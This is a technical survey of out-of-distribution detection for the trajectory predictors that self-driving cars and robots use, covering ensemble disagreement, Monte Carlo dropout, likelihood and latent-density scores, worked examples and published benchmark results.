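# Out-of-distribution detection for robots that share space with people, vehicles and other agents

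## How robots predict other agents, and what counts as out-of-distribution behaviour

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of noticing, while a machine-learning model is in use, that its inputs no longer resemble its training data. For a robot that moves among people and traffic, this model is usually the one that predicts where others will go. Self-driving cars and delivery robots plan their own motion around these predictions. The predictions are good for behaviour that is common in the training data but can be badly wrong for behaviour that is missing from it, often while looking just as plausible. A monitor runs alongside the prediction model and raises an alarm when this seems to be happening, ideally early enough for the robot to act more cautiously.

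### From sensing to planning

Most of these robots run perception, prediction and planning in sequence. Perception software detects objects in camera images and laser scans and tracks them over time. A trajectory predictor takes the recent positions of each surrounding agent, meaning any person, vehicle or other robot whose motion the robot does not control, and outputs that agent's likely future positions. The planner then chooses the robot's own motion. Planning algorithms use the predicted trajectories to exclude paths that could end in a collision, according to *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues (2025). If the predictor gets a pedestrian's future position wrong, the planner can fail to exclude a path that would hit them.

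*Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) points out that planners act on predicted futures rather than raw scenes, so a test that checks single camera frames can miss a wrong forecast. Some robots have no explicit forecast to check. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) describes networks that go straight from sensor data to steering without outputting a prediction, which makes their reasoning hard to inspect. It also describes a compromise in which engineers train the whole chain as one network but keep a prediction module inside it.

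Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager (2024), in *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles*, simulated a car approaching a pedestrian who is crossing a two-lane road. The car starts at 10 m/s and has to reach a point 70 m ahead; the pedestrian starts about 40 m ahead of the car. Ten small neural networks, trained on recordings of real people crossing a road, predict the pedestrian's motion. Each network takes the pedestrian's last 14 positions, a little under 0.6 seconds of walking, and outputs the next position. Feeding that output back in as if it were an observation gives the position after that, and so on to the end of the run.

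In half of the test runs, the pedestrian crosses as a real person once did. In the other half, the pedestrian starts the same way but after 1.3 seconds turns and runs at the car at 4.5 m/s, the top speed the simulation allows. Contreras and colleagues called this behaviour "insurance fraud". A car that kept using the networks' forecasts to plan failed to avoid the collision.

Two distances express how wrong a forecast was. Let $p_{t+\ell}$ be the agent's true position $\ell$ steps after time $t$, $\hat p_{t+\ell}$ the predicted one, and $L$ the number of steps in the forecast. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean gap over all steps, and final displacement error (FDE) is the gap at the last step:

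$$\mathrm{ADE}_t=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\lVert \hat p_{t+\ell}-p_{t+\ell}\rVert,\qquad \mathrm{FDE}_t=\lVert \hat p_{t+L}-p_{t+L}\rVert .$$

Suppose that when the person turns, the predictor outputs one more second of walking straight across at 1.1 m/s, but the person runs along the road towards the car at 4.5 m/s. After that second, the predicted and actual positions are 4.6 m apart, which is the FDE. The gap grew steadily, so the ADE is about 2.3 m. For comparison, Abdel Madjid and colleagues list an ADE of 0.74 m and an FDE of 1.68 m over four seconds for one predictor on the KITTI driving recordings.

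Predictors often output several futures, because a car in a lane marked for both straight ahead and left may do either. Benchmarks then compute these errors only for the future that came closest to the truth. Wang and colleagues object that a planner typically needs the most likely future, which may not be the one closest to the truth. Neither error can be computed until the future has happened, so a monitor must either judge the input immediately, without an error, or wait a few steps and compare the forecast with what the agent did.

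### Unfamiliar, wrong, dangerous, random

Motion unlike the recordings, a wrong forecast and danger to the car often occur separately in ordinary traffic, so a monitor that is good at detecting one may be useless for another. They are easy to confuse when the pedestrian runs at the car, because all three occur within a second or so.

An unfamiliar input can be harmless. For example, someone might cross in a straight line at a third of the slowest pace in the training data. The networks may well predict that person's path correctly, in which case nobody is at risk.

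A prediction can be wrong even when the input is familiar. Wang and colleagues note that predictors that output a single path per agent typically average over the possibilities, so the path may run halfway between a right turn and straight on. If the car is turning at an everyday junction and moving away from the robot, this error doesn't affect the robot. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example, in which a neighbouring car is predicted to stay in its lane but turns. The mistake matters a great deal if the car turns right, into the robot's lane, but the robot doesn't need to respond if the car turns left, away from it.

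A situation can be dangerous even when the predictor is right. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 5 m in front of a car travelling at 10 m/s and walks across exactly as forecast. Braking hard, at 7 m/s², the car still needs about 7 m to stop. An alarm about the predictor would not help here, so a different safeguard has to handle this case.

Human behaviour is also partly random. Suppose two people reach the kerb with the same last 14 positions, and one stops to let the car pass while the other walks on. No predictor could tell them apart from those positions, so the best possible output is a probability for each outcome. If the predictor gives those probabilities and the car slows enough to allow for both outcomes, the input is familiar, the prediction is correct and the car's response is safe.

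Researchers use the word *aleatoric* for uncertainty that comes from chance in the thing predicted, and *epistemic* for uncertainty that comes from what the model has not learned. Wang and colleagues divide the aleatoric part of human motion into intention (where the person is going) and execution (how exactly the person gets there). Their example of the epistemic kind is a construction site with a layout that the training data never contained. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) follows the usual practice of adding the two:

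$$\Sigma_{\text{total},t}=\Sigma_{\text{ale},t}+\Sigma_{\text{epi},t},$$

where each $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix, a description of how widely and in which directions the predicted quantity may scatter at time $t$. For spotting unfamiliar behaviour only the epistemic term is of interest. At a kerb where people may stop or walk on, the total is large every day of the week.

The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less clear than the formula suggests. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers have used each term for several different quantities. They show that the number most often reported as epistemic uncertainty is only an estimate of how much uncertainty unlimited new data would remove, and that this estimate can be far off. They also consider it misleading to say, as Kendall and Gal (2017)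 did, that epistemic uncertainty increases on examples outside the training data and aleatoric uncertainty does not. Any monitor that uses a model's epistemic uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs relies on a similar assumption.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty is not due to chance and remains after any amount of data from the conditions of use, yet disappears after a single observation of a different kind. A driving analogue might be uncertainty about how pedestrians react to a manoeuvre that the car never performs. Another million hours of the same driving would not resolve it, but one trial on a closed track could resolve much of it.

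A robot needs its predictor to report more uncertainty in unfamiliar situations, but often the predictor does not. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, describe many failures as silent, meaning that accuracy collapses while the forecasts stay spatially plausible and the reported uncertainty does not rise. Wang and colleagues likewise find that current systems often overestimate uncertainty in familiar scenes and underestimate it in novel ones. A confident forecast is therefore weak evidence that the situation is familiar.

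### What counts as a departure

*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) defines a distribution shift as any difference between $\mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}$, the distribution of trajectories from which the training data come, and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{test}}$, the distribution the robot meets in use. Data from the training distribution are in-distribution, and data from a different distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD).

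It is harder to say whether a single pedestrian's behaviour is out-of-distribution (OOD), because a distribution describes a population. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that there is no generally agreed definition of OOD data, and that a model may fail without any distribution shift, on rare inputs that a finite training set covers poorly. If one pedestrian in a hundred thousand runs at cars, both in the training population and on the street, then the runner is strictly in-distribution, but the predictor will probably still get the runner wrong. For safety, it matters whether the predictor can handle the input it is given, and "out-of-distribution" is a convenient but slightly inaccurate name for the cases where it can't.

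An agent can depart from the training data by doing something that the recordings lack, such as running at the car, driving erratically or breaking a traffic rule. Researchers who need many such cases often create them artificially. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) removed all left turns from the training set of the Argoverse driving recordings and used left turns as OOD cases in testing. It did the same with right turns, and with trajectories whose top speed exceeded the median observed speed. Turning left or driving slightly faster than the median is ordinary behaviour, and is OOD only relative to a training set that lacks it. A detection result on such a test is therefore weak evidence of how well the same monitor would detect a person behaving bizarrely.

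Place and weather can also change behaviour, and these changes affect everyone nearby and last for the whole trip. The Shifts recordings, which De Vita and colleagues also used, include Ann Arbor, Tel Aviv, rain, sleet and snow in the test set but not in the training set. Guo and Su describe a car reaching a snow-covered intersection where friction, visibility and the behaviour of nearby agents have all changed.

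A robot's own behaviour can cause a distribution shift in how other agents act. Rahaman and colleagues list couplings between agents among the causes of distribution shift, along with traffic density, road visibility and social norms. If pedestrians learn that a self-driving car always yields, they may step out sooner than anyone did in the recordings.

Machine learning also describes these events as covariate shifts, in which the inputs change but the relation between input and outcome does not, or concept shifts, in which the underlying process changes. Contreras and colleagues class their running pedestrian as a covariate shift, which fits once the run is under way. At the instant of the turn, however, the last 14 positions still show an ordinary walk and only the future is abnormal. A monitor that uses only those positions cannot react until they include part of the run.

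### Counting false alarms and misses

A monitor computes a score that should be higher the less familiar the observed behaviour is, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. It can raise a false alarm during ordinary behaviour or fail to raise one during unfamiliar behaviour. Contreras and colleagues counted both kinds of mistake in the simulated crossing, checking the monitor repeatedly during ten ordinary runs and, after the turn, during ten runs with a charging pedestrian.

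| Pedestrian's behaviour | No alarm | Alarm | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking as in the recordings | 258 | 12 | 270 |
| Running at the car | 20 | 210 | 230 |

The false alarm rate is the share of normal cases that raise an alarm, here 12 of 270, or 4.4%. The miss rate is the share of abnormal or dangerous cases that raise none, here 20 of 230, or 8.7%. (Papers on trajectory prediction also use "miss rate" for the share of forecasts that end too far from the truth, typically by more than 2 m. That is a fact about the predictor and has nothing to do with alarms.)

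Each "case" in these rates was a single check, made every five time steps. All 20 misses fell in the first two checks after the turn, two in each run, so the monitor caught every charging pedestrian, and the 8.7% miss rate reflects late detection. By the third check, most of the 14 positions in the predictor's input came from after the turn. The 4.4% false-alarm rate looks worse when converted to time. The 270 ordinary checks cover just under a minute of simulated driving, so 12 false alarms amount to about one every five seconds.

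Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. Farid and colleagues observe that a detector that always triggers has no misses but is useless. To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen OOD case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUROC of 100% is perfect, and 50% is equivalent to guessing. On the Shifts recordings, the five earlier results that De Vita and colleagues list for comparison range from 50.9% to 56.8%, which is close to guessing.

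A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. FPR@95, the false alarm rate when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the OOD cases, often gives a less favourable picture. On highway recordings, the best method in Guo and Su's comparison reached an AUROC of 93% but had an FPR@95 of 24%, so catching 95% of the abnormal cases meant raising an alarm on nearly a quarter of the normal ones.

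### The parts of a monitor

For the crossing, Contreras and colleagues used the disagreement among their ten networks about the pedestrian's next position as the score. They then set a threshold for the score by conformal prediction, which uses held-out normal examples to choose a threshold that limits false alarms.

Many monitors then gather evidence over time, because a single high value may be a false alarm. Guo and Su found that prediction errors switch between a low and a high mode even when nothing is OOD. They estimated the probability of a switch from one step to the next at 0.15 for cars following one another on a highway and 0.91 in zones full of pedestrians.

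The next step is to check whether the departure is relevant to the plan, meaning whether it could harm the robot. It could not when the neighbouring car turned away. The last step is the response. In the crossing, a fallback controller takes over and, without using the forecasts, keeps the car clear of every position that the pedestrian could reach at up to 4.5 m/s. When the monitor triggered the switch, the car avoided the pedestrian in every run. With the fallback controller on the whole time, the car also hit nobody but consistently failed to reach its goal.

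## Disagreement among several predictors

The monitor in the simulated crossing measured how much a set of ten networks, called an ensemble, disagreed about where the pedestrian would go next. Disagreement is an attractive score because it requires only several versions of the same predictor and no examples of strange behaviour.

### Why the networks diverge

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce the error on the training data. Different starting points lead to different final weights because many settings fit the data about equally well. The networks still produce similar outputs where data are plentiful, because training corrects any network that strays from the recordings. Where there are no data, a network's outputs don't affect the training error, so they depend on its random starting weights and on how it extends the patterns it has learned.

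Suppose the recordings contain people walking at 0.8 to 2 m/s. Every network will learn that someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers about 1.4 m in the next second. For someone running at 4.5 m/s, one network may still predict distance in proportion to speed, another may predict a speed near the highest in its data, and a third may predict a path that bends sideways. But nothing in training ensures that their predictions will differ. If the networks all extend the pattern in the same way, they will agree about the runner, even though the recordings contain no one like that.

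Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, who proposed deep ensembles in 2017, trained every network on the same data and relied on random starting points for variety. Bootstrapping adds variety by giving each network its own training set, drawn at random from the full set with replacement. A unique recording is missing from about 37% of these sets, whereas a group of a thousand similar recordings is well represented in all of them. Lütjens, Everett and How used bootstrapping in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* so that their networks would differ mainly on uncommon observations.

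### Turning disagreement into a score

Let $\hat p^{(i)}$ be the position that network $i$ of $n$ predicts for an agent at some future time. The mean and covariance of the predictions are

$$\bar p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat p^{(i)},\qquad \Sigma=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(\hat p^{(i)}-\bar p\bigr)\bigl(\hat p^{(i)}-\bar p\bigr)^{\mathsf T}.$$

The planner can use the mean as its forecast, and the monitor computes its score from the covariance, which in one dimension is the variance. Suppose five networks predict that a pedestrian will move 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 m in the next second. The mean is 1.0 m, the squared deviations add up to 0.02, and dividing by four gives a variance of 0.005 m². If the predictions are 0.4, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.6 m, the mean is still 1.0 m, so a planner that received only the mean could not distinguish the two cases, but the variance is 0.2 m², forty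 times as large.

In two dimensions, the largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ is the variance along the direction in which the networks disagree most. If the second set of predictions were spread along a diagonal instead of along the road, the variance on each axis would be only 0.1 m², but the largest eigenvalue would still be 0.2 m². Contreras and colleagues used this eigenvalue as their score, and they note that other summaries would also work, such as the trace, which adds the variances on the two axes.

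A forecast covers many time steps, so the monitor has to combine the disagreement at each step into one value. Averaging can hide a brief burst of disagreement. Taking the largest value catches the burst but makes false alarms from ordinary fluctuations more likely.

Many predictors output a variance as well as a position, to express how randomly they expect the agent to move. Nayak and Eskandarian (2025), in *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and constrained trajectory optimisation*, give the standard way to combine the two kinds of spread. If network $i$ outputs mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means, the total variance is

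$$\sigma_*^2=\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i^2}_{\text{mean of the variances}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{variance of the means}}.$$

The mean of the variances estimates the aleatoric part, and the variance of the means estimates the epistemic part. This formula divides by $n$ instead of $n-1$, so the variances in the example become 0.004 and 0.16 m². Suppose the networks that agree are predicting motion at a busy, familiar kerb, where each outputs a variance of 0.25 m² because people may stop or walk on. The networks that disagree are in an unfamiliar scene, and each outputs 0.04 m². The total is 0.254 m² in the familiar case and 0.20 m² in the unfamiliar one, so a monitor that used the total would rank the familiar case as more likely to be out of distribution, while one that used the variance of the means would rank the two correctly.

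### Monte Carlo dropout

Monte Carlo dropout obtains many differing predictions from one network, which takes less computation than training several networks. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step, which discourages the network from relying on any single unit. Engineers normally disable it after training, but Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 to leave it on during operation. The robot runs the same input through the network several times, with different units switched off each time, and computes the variance of the outputs as if they came from separate networks. Gal and Ghahramani showed that this approximates Bayesian inference, which would consider all possible settings of the network's weights according to how probable each is given the training data.

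*Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*, for example, uses 20 runs of the network for each prediction, with dropout probabilities of 15% to 20% depending on the layer. In some layers, the same units stay off at every time step of a run, so each run behaves more like one consistent network.

Dropout saves training time and memory, but the robot still has to run the network many times for each prediction. The variants also all come from one training run, which may make them too similar. Lütjens and colleagues cited earlier evidence that dropout is overconfident on novel observations, so they combined it with bootstrapping.

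### Two early systems

The system that Lütjens and colleagues presented in 2019 was meant to keep a robot further away from pedestrians who behave in unseen ways. In simulation, the robot had to reach a goal while avoiding one moving agent. An ensemble of small recurrent networks took the agent's recent positions and velocities and estimated the probability $P_{\text{coll}}$ that a candidate motion, a straight line at a given heading and speed, would end in a collision. The robot chose the candidate with the lowest cost

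$$\lambda_v\,\mathrm{Var}(P_{\text{coll}})+\lambda_c\,\mathrm{E}(P_{\text{coll}})+\lambda_g\,t_{\text{goal}},$$

where $t_{\text{goal}}$ is the estimated time to the goal and each $\lambda$ is a weight. The mean and variance came from running the bootstrapped networks repeatedly with dropout. This design has no threshold and raises no alarm. Disagreement makes a motion more expensive, so the robot tends to choose one that the networks agree is safe.

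During training, the other agent followed a cooperative rule in which both agents make room for each other. Lütjens and colleagues then degraded the robot's observations in four ways and recorded the variance. They summed it over all candidate motions and averaged it over 20 sessions of 50 episodes.

| Observations of the other agent | Average summed variance |
|---|---|
| As in training | 0.36 |
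| Random noise added (standard deviation 0.5) | 0.82 |
| Velocity hidden | 1.37 |
| 20% of observations missing | 1.93 |
| Position hidden | 2.41 |

With noise, hidden velocity or hidden position, the robot had fewer collisions than a version that ignored the variance. With missing observations, the two versions collided about equally often.

All four of these conditions imitate sensor faults. In the only test that resembled an unusual pedestrian, Lütjens and colleagues made the other agent uncooperative, and the variance did not rise significantly. They suggest that dropout was overconfident, or that the behaviour may not have been new to the networks, since cooperative agents also walk in straight lines when they are far away.

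Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, applied disagreement to the car's own plan. Each network $k$ in their ensemble learned from expert driving to output $q_k(y\mid x)$, the likelihood that an expert would drive path $y$ in scene $x$. The score of a plan is the variance of its log-likelihood across the networks:

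$$u(y)=\mathrm{Var}_k\bigl[\log q_k(y\mid x)\bigr].$$

Robust imitative planning also uses the ensemble to choose the plan. One version picks the plan with the highest average log-likelihood, and a more cautious version picks the plan with the highest worst-case log-likelihood. Suppose three networks give plan A log-likelihoods of −1, −2 and −9, and all give plan B −5. Plan A has the higher average (−4 against −5), but the cautious version chooses plan B because one network scores plan A as very unlike expert driving.

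Filos and colleagues trained the networks on one town in the CARLA driving simulator and tested them on tasks missing from the training data. Each task had 40 to 110 runs, and a run counted as a success if the car reached its destination without an accident or traffic violation.

| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 74% | 70% | 20% | 47% |
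| Ensemble, best average | 84% | 98% | 38% | 65% |
| Ensemble, best worst case | 87% | 88% | 42% | 63% |

Some of these differences are within the statistical error, but the roundabout results show that how a planner uses the ensemble matters. When the planner scored each plan using the network most favourable to it, it succeeded in only 6% of roundabout runs, worse than a single network. Even the cautious version failed in more than half of its roundabout runs. Filos and colleagues therefore added a variant that asks a human driver to take over when the variance is too high, then learns from what the driver does.

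For each method, the detection test used 50 scenes that had led to a crash and looked at the score four seconds before impact. In this test, the ensemble's variance was useful for anticipating crashes, but the likelihood from a single network was not. The paper gives no false alarm rate or miss rate. Most of the shifts were in the layout of the road, so the results are limited evidence of how well the method detects unusual behaviour by other road users.

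### How the score fails

The variance compares the networks with one another and never with the truth. If $y$ is the agent's true position in one dimension, the average squared error of the networks splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat p^{(i)}-y)^2=(\bar p-y)^2+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat p^{(i)}-\bar p)^2 .$$

Only the last term measures disagreement. Suppose the pedestrian in the earlier example breaks into a run and covers 3.0 m, while the five networks predict between 0.9 and 1.1 m. The average squared error is 4.004 m², of which disagreement accounts for 0.004 m². The disagreement score stays low because the networks all make nearly the same error. This is bound to happen at the instant of the turn in the simulated crossing, and it can persist if networks with the same architecture and training data extend the patterns they learned in the same way.

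An experiment in *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* suggests that networks with the same architecture agree too much. It used only the disagreement among networks to draw regions that should have contained a vehicle's true position 95% of the time. The regions contained it 25% of the time when the networks shared one architecture and 42% when their architectures differed slightly, although some networks in the second group were also larger, which may have helped. Part of the shortfall is expected, because disagreement leaves out the randomness of human driving. *Ensemble of Pre-Trained Models for Long-Tailed Trajectory Prediction* (2025) describes an earlier study in which an ensemble of a transformer, a graph network and a recurrent network made more diverse and more accurate predictions than an ensemble with a single architecture. More diversity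 does not guarantee detection, however, and earlier ensemble scores did little better than guessing on the Shifts recordings.

Disagreement can also be high when nothing is wrong. Some predictors are trained to make their possible futures differ from one another, so those futures vary widely even in everyday traffic. Contreras and colleagues met this problem when they applied their score to the futures of Trajectron++, a large predictor of this kind. Abnormal behaviour still raised the score, but less clearly than with their ten small networks. They compensated by flagging a whole trajectory if any step exceeded the threshold. This caught 92% of 230 abnormal trajectories but also flagged 14% of 6,230 normal ones.

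When each predictor outputs several possible futures, the monitor has to match similar futures across predictors before it computes a variance. If two networks both output "straight on" and "left" but list them in a different order, comparing the first future of each would show a large disagreement even though the networks agree.

Running many networks also takes time. Lütjens and colleagues needed 32 ms for 100 passes through very small networks on a modest processor, though they note that the passes can run in parallel. In *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction*, Marvi, Rist and colleagues (2025) tested a modern predictor and measured 5.6 ms for their single-pass method, almost nine times faster than the ensemble and dropout. The slower methods therefore took around 50 ms, half the interval between observations in the Argoverse recordings they used.

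Their alternative, evidential learning, trains one network to output both kinds of uncertainty directly. For each coordinate the network outputs a predicted position and three further numbers, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, from which

$$U_{\text{ale}}=\frac{\beta}{\alpha-1},\qquad U_{\text{epi}}=\frac{\beta}{(\alpha-1)\,\nu}.$$

The epistemic part is the aleatoric part divided by $\nu$, so it shrinks as the network's confidence in its predicted position increases. But $\nu$ is itself a learned output, so it may be wrong on exactly the inputs that are unlike the training data.

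In *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification*, Manas, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) instead replaced a predictor's last layer with one whose uncertainty depends on how far an input lies from the training examples. This increased the time per prediction from 5.6 to 7.4 ms.

### Recent comparisons

Studies from 2025 and 2026 compare ensembles to dropout on accuracy and on calibration, meaning whether a region that should contain the true position 95% of the time does. They do not test how well either method detects unfamiliar behaviour.

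The most detailed comparison is in *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*, which used drone recordings of German highways. The predictor used three seconds of motion to forecast the next five. The paper compared five networks with slightly different architectures to 20 dropout passes through one network. Both versions also modelled the randomness of driving.

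| Measure | One network | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE | 0.56 m | 0.44 m | 0.54 m |
| FDE | 1.76 m | 1.49 m | 1.79 m |
| True positions inside the 95% region | – | 62% | 67% |
| Correlation between uncertainty and error | – | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The ensemble was clearly more accurate, but both methods were overconfident. After a correction based on held-out recordings, both sets of regions contained the true position just over 95% of the time, and the ensemble's regions were narrower on average (2.1 m against 2.6 m). The correlations between uncertainty and error are weak, since a value of 0.34 means that uncertainty accounts for only about 12% of the variation in error. All the test data came from the same set of highway recordings as the training data, so the test included no deliberately out-of-distribution cases.

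Marvi and colleagues tested whether uncertainty identifies the worst forecasts. They discarded the most uncertain forecasts first and measured how quickly the error of the rest fell, using the area under the error curve, where lower is better. On Argoverse 2, the ensemble scored 0.34, partly because its error was lower before any forecasts were discarded. Dropout scored 0.40, worse than the 0.37 of the unmodified predictor, which used the amount of random motion it predicted as its measure of uncertainty.

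They also found that uncertainty and error were high in different scenes. Uncertainty was high when an agent drove jerkily or when its next move depended on someone else, as when a vehicle might or might not yield to a pedestrian. The largest errors came mostly from fast, straight driving, where a small mistake in speed adds up to many metres. A monitor that caught every large error would therefore raise many alarms about ordinary fast traffic.

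Two other studies did change the conditions, but neither compared ensembles with dropout or measured alarms. Manas and colleagues tested their predictor on scenes from Boston after training it in either Boston or Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. The average error of its most likely path was 4.27 m after training in Boston and 4.97 m after training in Singapore. They did not report whether the predictor's uncertainty could be used to tell the two cities apart.

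Nayak and Eskandarian trained three networks on public recordings of pedestrians, then filmed people walking in a corridor 3 m wide and treated those recordings as out-of-distribution. A simulated robot used the predicted uncertainty to decide how much room to leave. It passed a single pedestrian with at least 0.4 m to spare, and two with as little as 0.18 m. The pedestrians were recordings and could not react to the robot. Nayak and Eskandarian did not report whether the networks disagreed more on the corridor recordings than on the public ones, and a monitor based on disagreement would depend on that difference.

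## Density, reconstruction and gradient scores

An ensemble multiplies the computation, and its networks can all make the same wrong forecast. Researchers have therefore looked for scores that need only one predictor. Some measure how improbable an agent's motion was, and others measure how much the current scene differs from the training scenes.

### Likelihood of the observed motion

Many predictors output a probability distribution over an agent's future positions. A monitor can store the forecast for $h$ seconds ahead and, when that time comes, compute the surprisal of the agent's actual position $x$. The surprisal is $-\log P(x)$, where $P(x)$ is the forecast probability of that position.

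Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, describe two problems with using surprisal in traffic. It is above zero even when the agent does the most likely thing. It also requires dividing the road into cells, because a continuous distribution gives any exact position a probability of zero, and the score grows without limit as the cells shrink. They propose residual information instead:

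$$R(x)=\log\frac{\max_{x'}P(x')}{P(x)}.$$

The score $R$ is zero when the agent does the most likely thing, and it can be computed directly from probability densities because the cell size cancels. If the forecast is a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, and the agent ends up a distance $d$ from its centre, then $R=d^2/2\sigma^2$. The pedestrian who turned and ran at the car was 4.6 m from the forecast position after one second. That error gives a score of 42 if $\sigma$ is 0.5 m, but only 2.6 if $\sigma$ is 2 m, because the second forecast is much less certain.

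Residual information cannot rise until the agent's position has changed noticeably. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues also define a score called antithesis, which compares an older forecast with a new one for the same future moment and counts only outcomes that were unlikely and have become more likely. When a car brakes hard, its expected future position changes before its current position changes much, so antithesis can rise sooner than residual information. Antithesis stays low for a car that signals and then changes lane, because that outcome was already likely.

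They showed these scores on two real events, a sudden cut-in and an abrupt stop during a right turn, which are too few to estimate a false alarm rate. A single surprising position can also occur by chance, so Guo and Su look for a lasting change in a series of prediction errors.

Likelihood scores need a predictor whose probabilities are easy to compute. Schöller and Knoll (2021), in *FloMo*, built one from a normalizing flow, a chain of invertible functions that turns data $v$ into a variable $b$ with a simple distribution, such as a normal one. The density of the data is then

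$$\log p(v)=\log p(b)+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial b}{\partial v}\right|,$$

where the determinant measures how much the functions stretch or squeeze the space around $v$. FloMo computes the likelihood of a trajectory in one pass through the network.

### Density in the predictor's internal representation

Most predictors consist of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an agent's past, its neighbours and often a map into a list of numbers called a latent vector, and the decoder turns that vector into forecasts. A monitor can learn where the latent vectors of the training scenes lie, then give a new scene a higher score the fewer training vectors there are near its own. The monitor can compute this score before the agent's next action is observed.

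Kernel density estimation places a small bump on each of the $n$ training vectors $z_i$ and adds them up:

$$\hat p(z)\propto\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z-z_i\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right).$$

The bandwidth $h$ sets the width of the bumps. A training vector contributes 0.61 to the sum if it is one bandwidth away and 0.01 if it is three bandwidths away. A low density means the scene is unfamiliar.

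Other methods score a vector without estimating a density. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around most of the training vectors and uses the distance from that boundary as the score. Deep support vector data description (deep SVDD) trains the encoder to pack the training vectors into a small sphere and uses the distance from its centre. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the space at random. A vector in an empty region ends up alone after a few splits, so fewer splits mean a higher score.

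In *Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectories for Automated Driving* (2021), Wiederer, Bouazizi and colleagues tested some of these scores on a simulated two-lane highway. People drove two cars, sometimes normally and sometimes abnormally, for example by tailgating or driving the wrong way. Kernel density reached an AUROC of 86.3% and a one-class SVM 86.0%. A much simpler score, the error of predicting that each car keeps a constant velocity, reached 83.1%. The latent scores had a clearer advantage in false alarms. At the threshold that catches 95% of abnormal moments (FPR@95), they still flagged 50% of normal moments, against 75% for the constant-velocity error.

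All these methods can miss unusual scenes because they depend on what the encoder keeps. An encoder learns to keep the information that helped with forecasting on the training data and may discard the rest. If it discards the unusual part of a scene, the latent vector will resemble those of training scenes.

### The latent Gaussian mixture

Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, used a Gaussian mixture, which describes the training vectors with a few normal distributions instead of storing every vector. They started from an existing predictor called HiVT, whose encoder turns everything within 50 m of an agent into 128 numbers. After training the predictor, they froze it and fitted six normal distributions to the latent vectors of the training scenes. The score of a latent vector $z$ is its negative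 log-likelihood,

$$s(z)=-\log\sum_{c=1}^{6}\phi_c\,\mathcal N(z;\mu_c,\Sigma_c),$$

where $\phi_c$ is the weight of distribution $c$, and $\mu_c$ and $\Sigma_c$ are its mean and covariance. Suppose that straight driving and turning form two separate clusters. A scene halfway between them gets a high score even if each of its 128 numbers, taken alone, is within the normal range. Computing the score takes 0.05 ms.

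The test used the Shifts recordings. The training set contains 388,406 scenes from Moscow in dry weather. Of the 36,804 test scenes, 9,939 are OOD because of their city or weather. The table compares the mixture with other scores computed from the same predictor. Its last column again gives the area under the error curve, which measures how well each score identifies the worst forecasts. A perfect ordering would give 0.190 and a random one 0.536.

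| Score | AUROC for OOD scenes | Area under error curve (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Gaussian mixture | 56.8% | 0.440 |
| Average confidence of the forecasts | 54.6% | 0.440 |
| Distance-aware Gaussian process layer | 52.6% | 0.265 |
| Network trained to estimate the forecast error | 52.3% | 0.232 |
| Likelihood under the predictor's own output | 50.3% | 0.244 |

The mixture was the best at detecting OOD scenes but tied for worst at finding bad forecasts. Wiederer and colleagues concluded that the two tasks need different scores and ran the mixture alongside the error-estimating network.

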